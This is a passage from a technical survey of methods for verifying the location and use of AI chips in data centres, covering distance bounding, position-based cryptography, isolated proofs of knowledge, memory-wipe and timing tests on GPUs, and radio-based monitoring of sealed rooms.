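Rezabek and colleagues rely on the cloud company to vouch for a server's location. In their design, each server has a second security chip with a certificate from the company, and the protocol ties the two chips' reports together, so a customer can tell that the code runs in, say, Google's data centre. The customer must trust the company to protect its buildings and not to attack its own servers. Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by the damage an attack would do to the company's reputation. That is reasonable for a bank choosing a cloud provider, but much less useful for a treaty, where the company vouching for the location is the party under inspection.

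### Cages and clocks

The idea of physically isolating a device during a test is older than the TPM. *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) examined identity cards that use zero-knowledge proofs. Adi Shamir, one of the scheme's inventors, had reportedly said he could use his card in a Mafia-owned shop a million times without the owners learning to impersonate him.

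Bengio and colleagues showed how the shop's owners could still impersonate a customer. While the customer identifies himself in the shop, an accomplice presents a fake card at a bank. A secret radio link carries the bank's challenges to the shop, where the terminal passes them to the customer's real card, and carries the answers back. The shop learns nothing about the customer's secret, so the proof is still zero-knowledge, but the bank believes that the customer is standing at its counter. In another version, called the terrorist fraud, the real cardholder cooperates and answers from home. Mutual identification does not help, because the accomplices can forward those messages too.

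Their solution was to make the card answer from inside a closed box that acts as a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves. A fake box at the shop that lets signals out does no harm, because the accomplice's card is inside the bank's box and cannot receive them. The party that needs convincing therefore has to control the cage. In a data centre, that party is the verifier, but the operator usually built the walls.

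Bengio and colleagues note that other channels, such as ultrasound, might remain despite the cage, and that a hostile card might even drill a hole in it. A cage also does not stop a cardholder from lending out the card.

A verifier who cannot put the device in a box can use a clock instead. In *distance bounding*, which Brands and Chaum introduced in the 1990s, the verifier sends an unpredictable challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after time t, of which the device needs at least p to respond, the responder is at a distance of at most

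d = c(t − p) / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km a second. With p close to zero, a round trip of 1 microsecond places the responder within 150 metres.

In a data centre, a device 150 metres away could be in the same hall or in the building next door. To distinguish racks 3 metres apart, the verifier would have to resolve differences of 20 nanoseconds. It must also know the device's processing time to that precision, which rules out timing an ordinary attestation. Parno notes that a TPM took half a second or more to produce a signature, with considerable variation between chips. Even a variation of a tenth of a second would leave enough time to relay the request to a faster chip 15,000 km away and return the answer. Distance-bounding protocols therefore use replies that take almost no computation. Variation in processing time is also a problem for tests that time a GPU's calculations.

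The bound also applies to whatever device holds the key. If the operator has extracted a GPU's key and copied it to a small computer in the hall, the replies come from within 150 metres no matter where the GPU is.

### Colluders can fake a location

Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that if a prover's position is its only credential, no protocol using ordinary, non-quantum messages can verify that position against several cheats who work together. This includes protocols that try to locate a device by combining distance bounds from several verifiers. Each bound gives a sphere around one verifier, and the spheres overlap in a smaller region.

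The proof constructs an attack using a sphere of radius r around the claimed position, small enough that no verifier is inside. A cheating prover sits wherever a straight line from a verifier to the claimed position crosses the sphere. Each cheating prover receives its verifier's messages slightly before an honest prover at the centre would. It shares them with the others, with delays chosen so that all of them have each message at the same moment. They all then compute the honest prover's reply, and each sends it to its own verifier.

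Suppose the verifier is 1,000 metres from the claimed position and r is 30 metres. An honest prover would receive a message after 3.33 microseconds, and its reply would reach the verifier at 6.67. The nearest cheat receives the message at 3.23 microseconds and shares it with all the others by 3.43. The nearest cheat's reply then takes 3.23 microseconds to travel 970 metres, so it also arrives at 6.67. The cheats always finish sharing in time because two points on the sphere are at most 2r apart.

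The theorem holds even if the verifiers have unlimited computing power and the cheats do not, so using a harder mathematical problem would not make the protocol secure. But it assumes that every cheat can do what the honest prover does. Chandran and colleagues mention that verifiers could avoid the attack by giving each prover tamper-proof hardware that nobody can clone. A GPU with a secret key is meant to be such hardware. If the key exists in only one chip, distance bounds from several verifiers confine that chip to a region. Timing can therefore help locate GPUs, but its reliability depends on how well the chip resists physical attack.

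Chandran and colleagues also found an exception that needs no special hardware but assumes the cheats can store only a limited amount of data. One verifier broadcasts a very long random string, and a second verifier, on the other side of the claimed position, sends a short key that selects which bits of the string to report. The verifiers time their signals so that the string and key meet at the claimed position, where an honest prover can read off the right bits as they pass. A cheat nearer the first verifier receives the string before the key, so it can't tell which bits to store. If the cheats together can store half the string and the key selects 80 bits, storing half and guessing the rest succeeds with probability 0.75^80, or about one in 10 billion.

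Later work has been cautious about this exception. *Position-Based Cryptography And Multiparty Communication Complexity* (2017) points out that the security proofs also assume that the cheating parties cannot compute joint functions of their inputs, which is a strong restriction. In *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010), Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues, several of whom had written the original paper, call the setting relatively hard to justify in practice. It would be even harder to justify for the operator of a large data centre, who is unlikely to run out of storage.

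### Quantum protocols and their limit on entanglement

The attack requires each cheat to keep a copy of a message and send it on. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so Buhrman and colleagues asked whether quantum messages would stop the attack. In their protocol, one verifier sends a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, and the other sends an instruction for measuring it. A cheat who measures before the instruction arrives will often get the wrong result, and one who waits will reply too late to one verifier.

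This works if the cheats share no entanglement, a type of quantum correlation that has to be set up in advance. They then pass one round with probability at most about 0.89. If they also start every other round without entanglement, they pass 100 rounds with probability at most about 9 in a million. But Buhrman and colleagues also proved that cheats with enough entanglement can defeat any quantum protocol. Their attack needed a doubly exponential amount of it, which Beigi and König reduced to an exponential amount, as Speelman (2012) reports in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game*. Security therefore depends on a physical assumption about the cheats' equipment, and later research has studied how much entanglement a protocol can tolerate.

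*Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (Behera and Goyal, 2026) gives the newest answer. The prover stores a qubit, and at a random moment one of two verifiers asks for it back. Cheaters on either side of the claimed position have to be ready at every moment, so they keep teleporting the qubit to each other, which uses up entanglement each time. If time were continuous, any finite supply would run out. With real clocks, the cheaters' quantum memory has to grow with the number of moments the clock can distinguish, while the honest prover's does not. So far the result mainly shows what is possible in principle, because with the constants in the proof, bringing the cheaters' chance of success below one in a million would take more than 138 million rounds.

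*Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices* (Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, led from the US standards institute NIST, that shows what current hardware can do. The team placed two verifiers 195 metres apart and ran their protocol 335 times over two days. Without having to trust the quantum devices, they confined the prover to a volume about 4.5 times smaller than a classical protocol with the same delays could have guaranteed. The guarantee holds only against cheats who share almost no entanglement before each trial. It certifies that someone carried out a quantum measurement in the target region, so a data centre that passed would have proved only that a photon detector was there.

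### Isolated proofs of knowledge

The cage that Bengio and colleagues describe has to block all information. Damgård and colleagues asked in 2008 what a verifier can still prove if some gets through. They call a prover isolated if it exchanges at most L bits with outside helpers between receiving the verifier's first message and sending its own last reply, where L is the *isolation limit*.

The limit applies to bits of information, which can differ from the number of bits sent over a wire. If the prover and a helper have synchronised clocks, a single pulse in one of 1,024 time slots carries 10 bits.

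The verifier's protocol must exchange more than L bits. Otherwise the prover could forward the entire conversation to a helper who knows the secret and return the helper's answers. A longer protocol prevents complete forwarding but might not prevent a mixture of forwarding and guessing. Damgård and colleagues proved that a simple construction prevents both.

The construction repeats a short proof of knowledge many times. A standard example is Schnorr's protocol, in which the secret is a number w and everyone knows X = g^w, with g chosen so that nobody can feasibly compute w from X. One round goes as follows:

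1. The prover picks a random number k and sends a = g^k.
2. The verifier sends a random bit e, either 0 or 1.
3. The prover replies with z = k + e·w, and the verifier checks that g^z = a·X^e.

A prover who can answer both possible challenges for the same a knows k and k + w, and so can subtract to get w. A prover without w can therefore prepare for only one of the two challenges, and fails half the time.

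For an isolation limit L and a security level s, the verifier runs L + s rounds in sequence, each with a one-bit challenge. The theorem is that if the prover does not have the secret, the verifier accepts with probability at most 2^−s. A prover "has" the secret if someone could compute it from what the prover held and received.

The proof counts the ways a cheat can win. The verifier's bits trace a path through a tree that branches in two at every round, so there are 2^(L+s) equally likely paths. Consider a round at which two winning paths separate. The prover must have a correct answer to both challenges there, since both paths win. If it could give either answer without help, it would reveal that it had the secret when questioned again from the same point. It must therefore have asked for help whichever bit came. That can happen at most L times on any path, so there are at most 2^L winning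 paths. The chance of being on one is

2^L / 2^(L+s) = 2^−s

With L = 1,000 and s = 80, the verifier runs 1,080 rounds. A cheat whose helper will not reveal the secret can do no better than ask for help in 1,000 rounds and guess in the other 80, so it succeeds with probability at most 2^−80, or less than one in 10^24. If a and z are 256 bits long, the whole exchange is about 554,000 bits, or 69 kilobytes.

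The proof does not require full isolation, because it limits only the number of messages coming in from the helpers. Those messages can be any length, and the prover can send out as much as it likes. If the barrier leaks steadily, a longer test lets in more messages. Suppose a round takes a millisecond and 100 messages get in each second. In n rounds, 0.1n messages arrive, so the verifier needs n to be at least 0.1n + 80, which gives 89 rounds. At 1,000 messages a second, one message arrives per round, so no number of rounds is enough.

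Damgård and colleagues also give more efficient versions. In one, the verifier first sends a random string of L + s bits, and the prover has to include the whole string in its hash calculations. A prover that can send out only L bits cannot give a helper the entire string, so it has to do the calculations itself. For large L, this protocol exchanges barely more than L bits in total and has only four messages. It relies on a limit on the prover's outgoing data, so the choice of protocol depends on whether the verifier can limit incoming or outgoing data.

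They suggest isolating a device with a Faraday cage, with proximity combined with the speed-of-light limit, or, for a smart card, with a meter on its power supply, because sending a lot of data takes far more energy than the card normally uses. A server full of GPUs draws so much power that its communications would be hard to detect with a power meter.

The theorem does not limit what the prover received before the test, so Parno's attack still works if the malware already carries an extracted key. The malware has the secret and can pass without outside help. With L = 1,000, a helper could also send a 256-bit key during the test. An isolated proof therefore establishes that the key is inside the room. To conclude that the GPU is there too, the verifier must also assume that the key cannot leave the GPU.

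### Proving that nothing restricts a key

*Complete Knowledge* (Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, 2023) deals with a negative claim similar to "there are no other chips". Alice wants to prove that no hidden arrangement restricts how she can use her secret key. This matters in online voting because Alice could generate her voting key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) programmed to sign only ballots for Bob, then sell a briber the guarantee that she will vote for nobody else.

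An ordinary proof of knowledge cannot rule this out, because the standard definition treats everything on the prover's side as one machine. Alice and her TEE together have the key and can answer every challenge, even though Alice cannot vote against Bob. Even sending the key to the verifier does not prove that Alice knows it. If the verifier also runs inside a TEE, the key may pass between the two TEEs without any person seeing it.

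Kelkar and colleagues solve this by making the proof depend on hardware that gives Alice access to the key. One scheme uses a TEE whose program shows Alice the key on request and attests that it does so. The other uses a mining chip, a processor built to compute cryptocurrency hashes quickly. Alice has to solve a puzzle within a time limit that only such a chip can meet. To do so, she almost certainly has to give the chip two answers of the kind used in step 3 of Schnorr's protocol, for the same a but different challenges. Together, these answers reveal the key, and Alice can read them because mining chips accept only unencrypted input.

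The security proofs for both schemes assume that certain hardware does not exist. The TEE scheme fails if someone can run one TEE inside another, and the mining scheme fails if a TEE can hash as fast as a mining chip. Kelkar and colleagues make this assumption explicit in their formal definition, which includes a set of all devices that can be built in practice. They prove that a restriction is absent by assuming that a type of machine does not exist, which may be acceptable for a technology nobody has developed. A verifier looking for undeclared GPUs cannot make the corresponding assumption, because the operator might be hiding ordinary GPUs.

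The guarantee is also only that some entity has seen the full key. If Alice rents a mining chip, that entity may be the chip's owner. Kelkar and colleagues consider this enough to deter vote-selling, since few people would sell a vote if a stranger might learn a key that also controls their money.

### Chips that take no part in the test

A silent chip exchanges nothing with the device under test, so it meets every isolation limit, including L = 0, and isolating the device does not affect the chip. The two-world argument therefore also applies inside a sealed room. Similarly, a distance bound limits how far away the responder is, but not how many other GPUs are just as close.

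This hardly matters for an identity card, because the bank puts the card alone in a box that anyone can see is empty, then closes the door. A data hall, however, has already been filled by its operator, perhaps with thousands of machines, cupboards and locked side rooms. Someone therefore has to carry out a *baseline inspection*, a search that establishes what is there when monitoring begins, and no new hardware can be allowed across the boundary afterwards.

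Isolation makes such a search more informative because it rules out the relay between two buildings. Suppose inspectors find 1,024 GPUs in a hall, cut the hall off from outside help, and obtain isolated proofs for 1,024 different keys. If each key exists in only one GPU, the hall contains at least 1,024 declared GPUs. If the search also missed nothing, the hall contains only the 1,024 GPUs that inspectors found, so all of them are declared. If inspectors had obtained proofs for only 900 keys, they would need an explanation for at least 124 of the GPUs. But if the search missed a side room with 256 more GPUs, all 1,024 proofs would still succeed.

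## Tests that fill a chip's memory or time its answers

An isolated proof can show that a GPU's key is in a sealed room, but not what the GPU is doing. A memory-filling test comes closer to ruling out undeclared work. The verifier fills a device's memory with random data, then checks that the data is still there. If all the data remains, the device has no room for anything else, such as an undeclared model.

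### Filling the memory

Consider a server with 1.5 terabytes of memory and a network link that carries 400 gigabits a second. The test runs as follows:

1. The operator stops its own work on the server.
2. The verifier sends 1.5 terabytes of random data, and the server writes it over everything in its memory. This is 12 trillion bits, so the transfer takes 30 seconds.
3. The verifier picks a small block of memory at random, asks for its contents and starts a clock.
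4. The server looks up the block and returns it. The verifier checks the contents and the time taken, then asks for another block.

The data has to be random so that the server cannot compress it. If the verifier sent 1.5 terabytes of zeros, the server could store only the number of zeros and keep the rest of its memory free.

Suppose the operator secretly keeps 15 gigabytes, or 1% of the memory, for its own use. The server then lacks about 1% of the blocks, so it answers r questions correctly with probability 0.99^r. That probability falls below 1% after 459 questions. If the operator keeps only 1 gigabyte, the verifier needs about 6,900 questions to reach the same threshold, which take seven seconds at a millisecond each.

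*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that a cheating operator gains little by storing a mixture of the data instead of dropping whole blocks. Part of the proof is a counting argument. If the memory holds N bits and the operator keeps y of them for other uses, the rest can be in only 2^(N−y) states, but there are 2^N possible sets of random data. For all but a fraction 2^−y of those sets, the server must get at least one block wrong. A second result limits how many blocks it can get right. With blocks of 256 bits, the verifier needs 754 questions instead of 459 to be equally sure of detecting the missing 1%.

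### Why the answer has to be fast

These figures assume that the server gets no help from other machines. If it can store the random data on another machine, it can fetch each block when the verifier asks for it and use its own memory for other work.

Most earlier erasure protocols assumed that the device was isolated. The first one based on cryptography, by Perito and Tsudik, filled the memory and then required a checksum of the contents, which another machine could compute just as well. Bursuc and colleagues allow a helper with unlimited memory and computing power. It can communicate with the device at any time except between a question and its answer, and the verifier enforces this with a deadline, as in distance bounding. The device only has to look something up to answer, because a long calculation would leave time to consult the helper.

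In a data centre, the deadline must be very short. According to Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* (2026), a server can read a block from its main memory in about 100 nanoseconds, and fast data-centre switches add only microseconds. A one-millisecond deadline would therefore let any machine on the site help the server answer, and even a machine 100 kilometres away if it had a direct optical fibre. To distinguish the server's own memory from that of a machine in the next rack, the verifier would need a timing device very close to the server and a deadline of perhaps a few microseconds, or someone would have to unplug the server's other cables.

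The helper could be an ordinary server with no GPUs. With 1.5 terabytes of memory, it could hold the random data for an eight-GPU server, leaving all eight GPUs free.

### Wiping an AI server

Sending the random data takes much longer for larger systems. Amodo Design, an engineering company, estimates that a rack would need 500 terabytes, or two to three hours over one 400-gigabit link. It therefore used another protocol from Bursuc and colleagues, in which the device generates its own data from a short seed. The device computes a series of hashes called labels, most of which depend on earlier ones:

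L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p_1) ‖ … ‖ L(p_k))

Here p_1 to p_k are the positions that lead to position n in a fixed graph. The device keeps some of the labels as its random data. A cheat could now discard a label and recalculate it on request, so the graph has to make this slow. Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph in which recovering a missing label takes a chain of at least γ hashes, whichever labels the cheat kept. The test works if the device can't compute γ hashes before the deadline. In their example, 112 questions are enough to detect 6 kilobytes of malware in a 100-kilobyte device with 99.9% probability, under a mild restriction on how the malware cheats.

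Amodo Design tried this on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The server's main processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 within a one-millisecond deadline, so the company set γ at 65,536 for the main memory. A single graph covering 130 gibibytes would have taken more than 60 hours to calculate, because the processor had to compute about 2,084 labels for each one it kept. Splitting the memory into many smaller graphs made the wipe far faster. The company estimates that wiping a compute tray from NVIDIA's GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

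That figure is scaled up from smaller tests, and nobody has timed a complete wipe. It replaces results in an earlier version of the post, which left out part of the security requirement. The only full demonstration was on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, where the program erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive.

Disks are much slower. Amodo Design's one-terabyte test drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes a second, but averaged about 160 over the whole disk and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that speed, filling the 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours.

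The verifier also has to wipe everything at once, since an operator could otherwise move its data to a part not yet wiped. For the 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, filling 1.5 terabytes per server in 30 seconds would take 128 links carrying a total of 51 terabits of random data a second. Amodo Design's one-millisecond deadline is too short for the operator to recalculate data, but it leaves plenty of time to fetch it from a silent server nearby.

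### Where the timing idea came from

Researchers first timed a device's answers to check its software. In the early 2000s, a system called SWATT made small embedded devices compute a checksum over their memory within a set time. To hide, malware would have to redirect some reads to a clean copy of the original program, and the extra steps would make the answer late. *Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) brought the idea to an Intel Xeon processor and used it, without special security hardware, to detect malware hidden in the operating system.

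Neither system came with a proof that a cheat could not find a faster method. Bursuc and colleagues report several attacks on SWATT by other researchers and attribute them mainly to its ad hoc checksum and time limits. Doku and Dinda (2025) call both systems "largely heuristic" in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS*. Later theorists worked out conditions under which such a test would be secure, and Gligor and Woo proved how much time and memory a particular checksum needs in a realistic model of a computer.

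Doku and Dinda implemented Gligor and Woo's theory on a small ARM board. Their system checks 192 kilobytes of fast memory 500 times in about 10 seconds and can detect a single instruction of malware, with almost no misses and few false alarms. The verifier has physical possession of the board, which would not be easy to arrange for another country's data centre.

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) adapted the approach to NVIDIA's A100 GPU. Its checksum program occupies all of the GPU's processors and as many of its registers (its fastest storage) as it can. If a cheat adds code that needs another register, some data spills into slower memory, where access takes 30 clock cycles instead of 4. The verifier runs in a TEE on the same machine's main processor and needs the GPU's model, number of cores and clock speed.

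SAGE also assumes that the program runs on the fastest GPU available, because a faster one could compute the checksum for a compromised GPU and still answer in time. The verifier can't know which GPU is fastest without a complete list of the GPUs within reach, and a verifier looking for undeclared chips doesn't have that list.

### Timing and memory measurements on GPUs

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a verifier can infer what a GPU is doing without trusting the GPU or the computer around it. Its memory test takes up most of a GPU's memory but lets other work continue. The verifier first stores 60 gigabytes of random data on an NVIDIA H100. Later, without warning, it sends fresh nonces. The GPU has to combine these with the stored data in a calculation that reads heavily from memory, then return a hash of the result.

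The team made 550 measurements to compare response times with the data in the GPU's own memory and in the server's main memory. Responses were more than 350 milliseconds slower when the data was in main memory, and the two sets of times were easy to tell apart. The team also ran language models on the GPU during the test. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, did not fit in the GPU's memory alongside the random data, so some of that data spilled into main memory and the response was noticeably late.

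An H100 normally has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the test leaves about 20 for other work. That is enough to run a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, which takes up 14 gigabytes.

An operator could also try to move the random data out after one challenge and bring it back before the next one. Monfared and colleagues counter this by waiting a random time, uniformly distributed up to two minutes, before each new challenge. The next challenge then has an 8% chance of coming within the first ten seconds. An operator who cheated only in those ten seconds would probably go undetected a few times, but would have about a 0.5% chance of going undetected for an hour.

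The team tried three other tests, which keep the GPU busy instead of filling its memory. The first is a search for an input whose hash falls below a set value. The second is a long series of squarings that must be done in order, and the third is a puzzle built from large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI models. The team ran the first two on an older T4 GPU and the third on an H100. Running a language model on the same GPU delayed the answers, and in the hash and matrix tests, larger models caused longer delays.

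Solving times for those two puzzles vary a lot by chance, so the verifier has to add up the times from many puzzles. Under Monfared and colleagues' formula, a verifier using 20 puzzles with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject any GPU that took more than 1.39 times the expected total. If solving speed falls in proportion to the capacity diverted, a GPU that had diverted half its capacity would fail about 93% of the time, but one that had diverted a tenth would fail only about 13%. To detect the smaller diversion with 90% probability, the verifier would need about 770 puzzles.

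These puzzles also used more power and left less capacity for legitimate work. The memory test barely affected speed or power, but it occupies 60 gigabytes that an operator might need.

Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds for their measurements or report how often the tests raise false alarms or miss cheating. They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. Their results show clearly that one storage location is slower than another, but they are weaker evidence of how well the tests would work against an operator who has months to find ways to evade them.

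Monfared and colleagues also looked at whether a verifier could tell that a different GPU had answered. Different GPU models make slightly different rounding errors, so a fixed calculation can identify the model. It can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model, and they accept that an identical GPU might answer instead. An undeclared H100 could therefore hold the 60 gigabytes and reply for a declared one, since a few microseconds of network delay would be too small to notice in a gap of 350 milliseconds. The operator would gain little from this, because the undeclared GPU would have to give up its own memory.

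### What a pass establishes

A device that passes a memory-filling test had almost no spare memory during the test, provided that the verifier knew its capacity and nothing else was holding the data. The test shows only that the device has at least as much memory as the verifier filled, so the verifier must learn the capacity another way. If an operator declares 1.5 terabytes but has installed 2, the test fills the declared part and leaves 500 gigabytes free. Extra memory would be hard to add to a GPU, where it is built into the package, but it is easy to add to a server, so someone has to open the case and check how much is installed.

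Full memory does not quite rule out other computation either. In catalytic computation, a program borrows memory that is full of other data and restores that data when it finishes. The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes this as unlikely to be of much practical use, and treats work that an operator passes to the server's main processor or disks as a greater concern. The note does not check whether an H100 could meet the necessary time limits, and it omits communication between GPUs. It also suggests that there may be simpler ways to show that GPUs are idle, such as checking a data centre's power use and cooling.

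All these tests work only on devices the verifier can address, so undeclared GPUs can keep training a model while the declared ones pass. The tests are more useful for limiting undeclared work on declared chips. Amodo Design proposes combining memory wipes, network taps and re-runs of some declared computations to check that the operator has declared all the work on a cluster. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, treats "memory pinging" as an optional addition to network taps.

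For example, a secret training run on a trillion-parameter model might have to keep 10 terabytes of weights and other training data from one day to the next. If the verifier wipes the cluster every day and limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabytes a second, the operator would need nearly twelve days to copy that much out, so it would lose most of its progress at every wipe. A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3% of the cluster's time.

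This works only if the wipe covers every place where the operator could keep the data. The 43 minutes does not include wiping disks, so disks would have to be kept outside the cluster or wiped separately. Some memory will also remain unwiped because it has to hold the wiping software. Amodo Design expects this to be less than 1 gibibyte in total. If each of the 256 trays in a 1,024-GPU cluster of this type kept a full gibibyte, together they could hold a model of about 137 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

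## Experiments that detect changes in a sealed room or enclosure by radio

Memory wipes and timed puzzles only test devices that respond to the verifier. Radio waves can reveal any sizeable object in a room, including a GPU that is switched off. Carrying a new server into a metal room changes how radio signals bounce around inside, and a receiver in the room can detect the change. A chip that arrives after the verifier has measured the room would not be silent in the sense of the two-world proof, because it would change the signal the verifier receives.

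The operator owns the room, the receiver and the line to the verifier, so it could record the signal from the undisturbed room and replay it indefinitely. The usual remedy is a sensor that signs its readings with a secret key, but an operator with the sensor in its own building might extract the key, as it might from a GPU.

### Proving a physical fact over a digital line

In 2015, Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues proposed a method that does not need the key. In a *virtual proof of reality*, a prover convinces a distant verifier of a physical fact, such as an object's temperature, by exchanging digital messages. The verifier does not have to trust any sensor at the prover's end.

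These proofs rely on a *physical unclonable function* (PUF), an object whose reaction to an input depends on random details of its structure that nobody can copy, including the manufacturer. One example is a piece of transparent plastic full of tiny particles. A laser beam shone through it produces a pattern of bright and dark spots, which changes with the angle of the beam. The input (here, the angle) is called the *challenge* and the output (the pattern) is the *response*. To serve as a sensor, the object must also react to the condition that the verifier wants to know about:

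R = F(C, S, E)

R is the response, C the challenge, S the structure of the object and E its condition, such as temperature. Before handing the object over, the verifier records its responses to a secret list of challenges at several temperatures. Later, the verifier sends one of these challenges and looks up which recorded response matches the new one. Researchers have demonstrated such proofs for temperature, the distance between two objects and the destruction of an object.

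Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, applied the idea to a whole room. Here the structure S includes the walls and everything between them, and the goal is to prove that S has not changed.

### A container with twenty mirrors

The team had nuclear warheads in mind. About 70% of the world's warheads are in storage, and no agreement covers them because they are hard to monitor. A state might accept a single visit to a bunker but refuse cameras or regular inspections.

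The experiment used a steel container 6 metres long, 2.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high, with some empty 55-gallon steel drums inside. One antenna sent radio signals and another received them after they bounced off the walls and drums. Twenty small aluminium mirrors stood around the antennas, each on a motor that could turn it to 200 positions. A challenge is a setting of all 20 mirrors, and the response is the strength of the received signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz.

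The mirrors are there to prevent replay. With a fixed arrangement, the operator could send the same recording every time, which Johannes Tobisch compares, in Ruhr University Bochum's *Monitoring nuclear weapons stockpiles with radio waves*, to "sticking a photo in front of a surveillance camera". With the mirrors, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier visits the site and installs the mirrors and antennas, and the room is then sealed.
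2. The verifier picks random mirror settings, measures the response to each and takes the list home. The operator must not learn which settings are on it.
3. From then on, the verifier sends settings from the list over an ordinary connection. Each time, the operator has to turn the mirrors, take a measurement and return the result within a short agreed time.
4. The verifier compares the result with the recorded response, then deletes that entry so that it never asks the same question twice.

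The verifier can also mix in random settings that are not on the list. It cannot check the answers to these, but the operator doesn't know which ones they are, so it has to answer every setting properly.

Tobisch and colleagues suggest requesting a measurement about once a minute, so that the operator has no time to tamper with the room in between. Max Planck Society's *Trust is good, control is safer* gives the example of one request an hour. That would give someone time to enter, tamper with the room and leave, as long as they put everything back almost exactly where it was. An hourly measurement may still be frequent enough to detect hidden GPUs, since the operator would have to remove them from the room before each one.

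Setting the mirrors and measuring the response takes about 0.4 seconds. Asking one question a minute for a year requires a list of 525,600 entries, which the verifier would need about two and a half days on site to collect.

### What the container experiment measured

The same mirror setting never gives exactly the same response twice, because of measurement noise and changes in temperature and humidity. The verifier therefore needs a measure of how far apart two responses are. Tobisch and colleagues used the ordinary Euclidean distance, adding up the squared differences at the 100 frequencies and taking the square root:

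d(a, b) = √((a_1 − b_1)² + … + (a_100 − b_100)²)

Over four weeks, repeated measurements of the same setting differed much less from each other than measurements of two different settings did. The container stood indoors and nobody disturbed it between experiments, so this was a fairly easy test of stability.

To find out how small a change the system could detect, the team put one drum on a motorised table and moved it in steps of a quarter of a millimetre. After about 1 millimetre, the average mismatch over 100 mirror settings was more than three standard deviations above the average for the undisturbed room. After 7.5 millimetres, it was as large as when they removed the drum. The system can therefore detect very small movements, but the verifier cannot tell from the size of a mismatch whether somebody nudged an object or removed it.

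The team used the three-standard-deviation threshold in its analysis and did not report a false-alarm rate for a working version of the system. If the noise followed a normal distribution, an undisturbed room would cross that threshold on about 1 question in 740. That would mean about two false alarms a day at one question a minute, or about one a month at one question an hour. A verifier could reduce false alarms by asking again after a bad answer or by requiring several bad answers in a row.

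The remaining tests concern an operator who changes the room and then tries to supply the old responses, which it might have recorded in advance. The mirrors have 200^20 possible settings, or about 10^46, but many of these give nearly the same response. By turning one mirror at a time, the team found that a rotation of 44 degrees changed the response enough for the verifier to detect the difference even weeks later. Each mirror therefore has about eight distinct positions, which gives the whole system at least 8^20, or about 10^18, distinct challenges. Measuring all of them at 0.4 seconds each would take roughly 15 billion years.

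The operator could instead measure some of the responses and train a machine-learning model to predict the rest. The team tried this with four standard methods and up to 1.28 million measurements. A neural network did best, but a million measurements were not enough for it to fool the verifier when 16 or 20 mirrors were in use. Its errors shrank steadily as the data grew, and the team projected from that trend that about 3 million measurements would break a system with 16 mirrors and 11 million would break one with 20. Collecting 11 million measurements would take about eight weeks.

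That projection matters because the operator has the apparatus in its own building and can run it day and night. The version in the experiment might therefore protect a room for only about two months, although the team's definition of a successful attack favoured the attacker. If the amount of data an attack needs keeps growing as it did between 16 and 20 mirrors, somewhere between 35 and 40 mirrors would be enough to protect a room for five years. This is a rough extrapolation, and a better attack could invalidate it. Tobisch and colleagues assume that better neural networks would reduce the data needed only by a constant factor, but a factor of ten would cut eight weeks to less than six days.

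The researchers ruled out two further attacks by argument. An operator could try to simulate the room on a computer, but they estimated that this would require solving for about a trillion unknowns within seconds, a thousand times more than in the largest supercomputer simulations at the time. The operator could also try to build an exact copy of the room. To make that harder, inspectors could bring in irregularly shaped objects, such as balls of aluminium foil crumpled just before the room is sealed.

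The main advantage over attestation is that there is no secret key on the operator's premises to steal. The secret is the verifier's list, which the verifier keeps at home. However, the response does not show where the room is. It depends on the inside of a metal container, so an operator who moved the whole container without shifting its contents could probably keep giving correct answers.

### Needles in a server case

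The same research group had earlier tried radio inside a computer case. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) wanted to protect a computer from someone who opens the case or drills into it to tap its circuits. Two antennas inside the case take a reference measurement when the computer is set up, and a monitor compares each new measurement with it. If the difference is too large, the computer deletes its secrets. The system has no mirrors or remote verifier because the researchers assumed that the computer's owner is honest and the attacker is an outsider.

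Signal strength in a case can differ by several orders of magnitude from one frequency to another, so Staat and colleagues used a measure of difference that gives weak frequencies as much weight as strong ones. If the strength at some frequency was a in the reference and is b now, the difference is

1 − 2ab / (a² + b²)

This score is 0 if nothing has changed and approaches 1 if the two values are very different. For example, a signal that has fallen to half its former strength scores 0.2. The monitor averages these scores over all frequencies.

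A robot pushed metal needles through holes in the lid so that it could repeat the same intrusion many times. In the first tests, which used an empty aluminium box, a needle 0.3 millimetres thick became noticeable about 10 millimetres below the lid, and a 0.1-millimetre needle was detectable at 16 millimetres. A circuit board or a radio-absorbing mat in the box weakened the effect, but with the mat in place, the 0.3-millimetre needle was still detectable at every position when pushed in 45 millimetres.

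The second target was a working Dell server, where conditions were much less favourable. The measurements jumped when the power supply's fans started and again when the server booted. Once it was running, they rose and fell with the load on the processors, whose temperature varied by more than 20°C. To compensate, Staat and colleagues first took 300 measurements under random loads with no needle present, then ignored the 30% of frequencies that had varied most.

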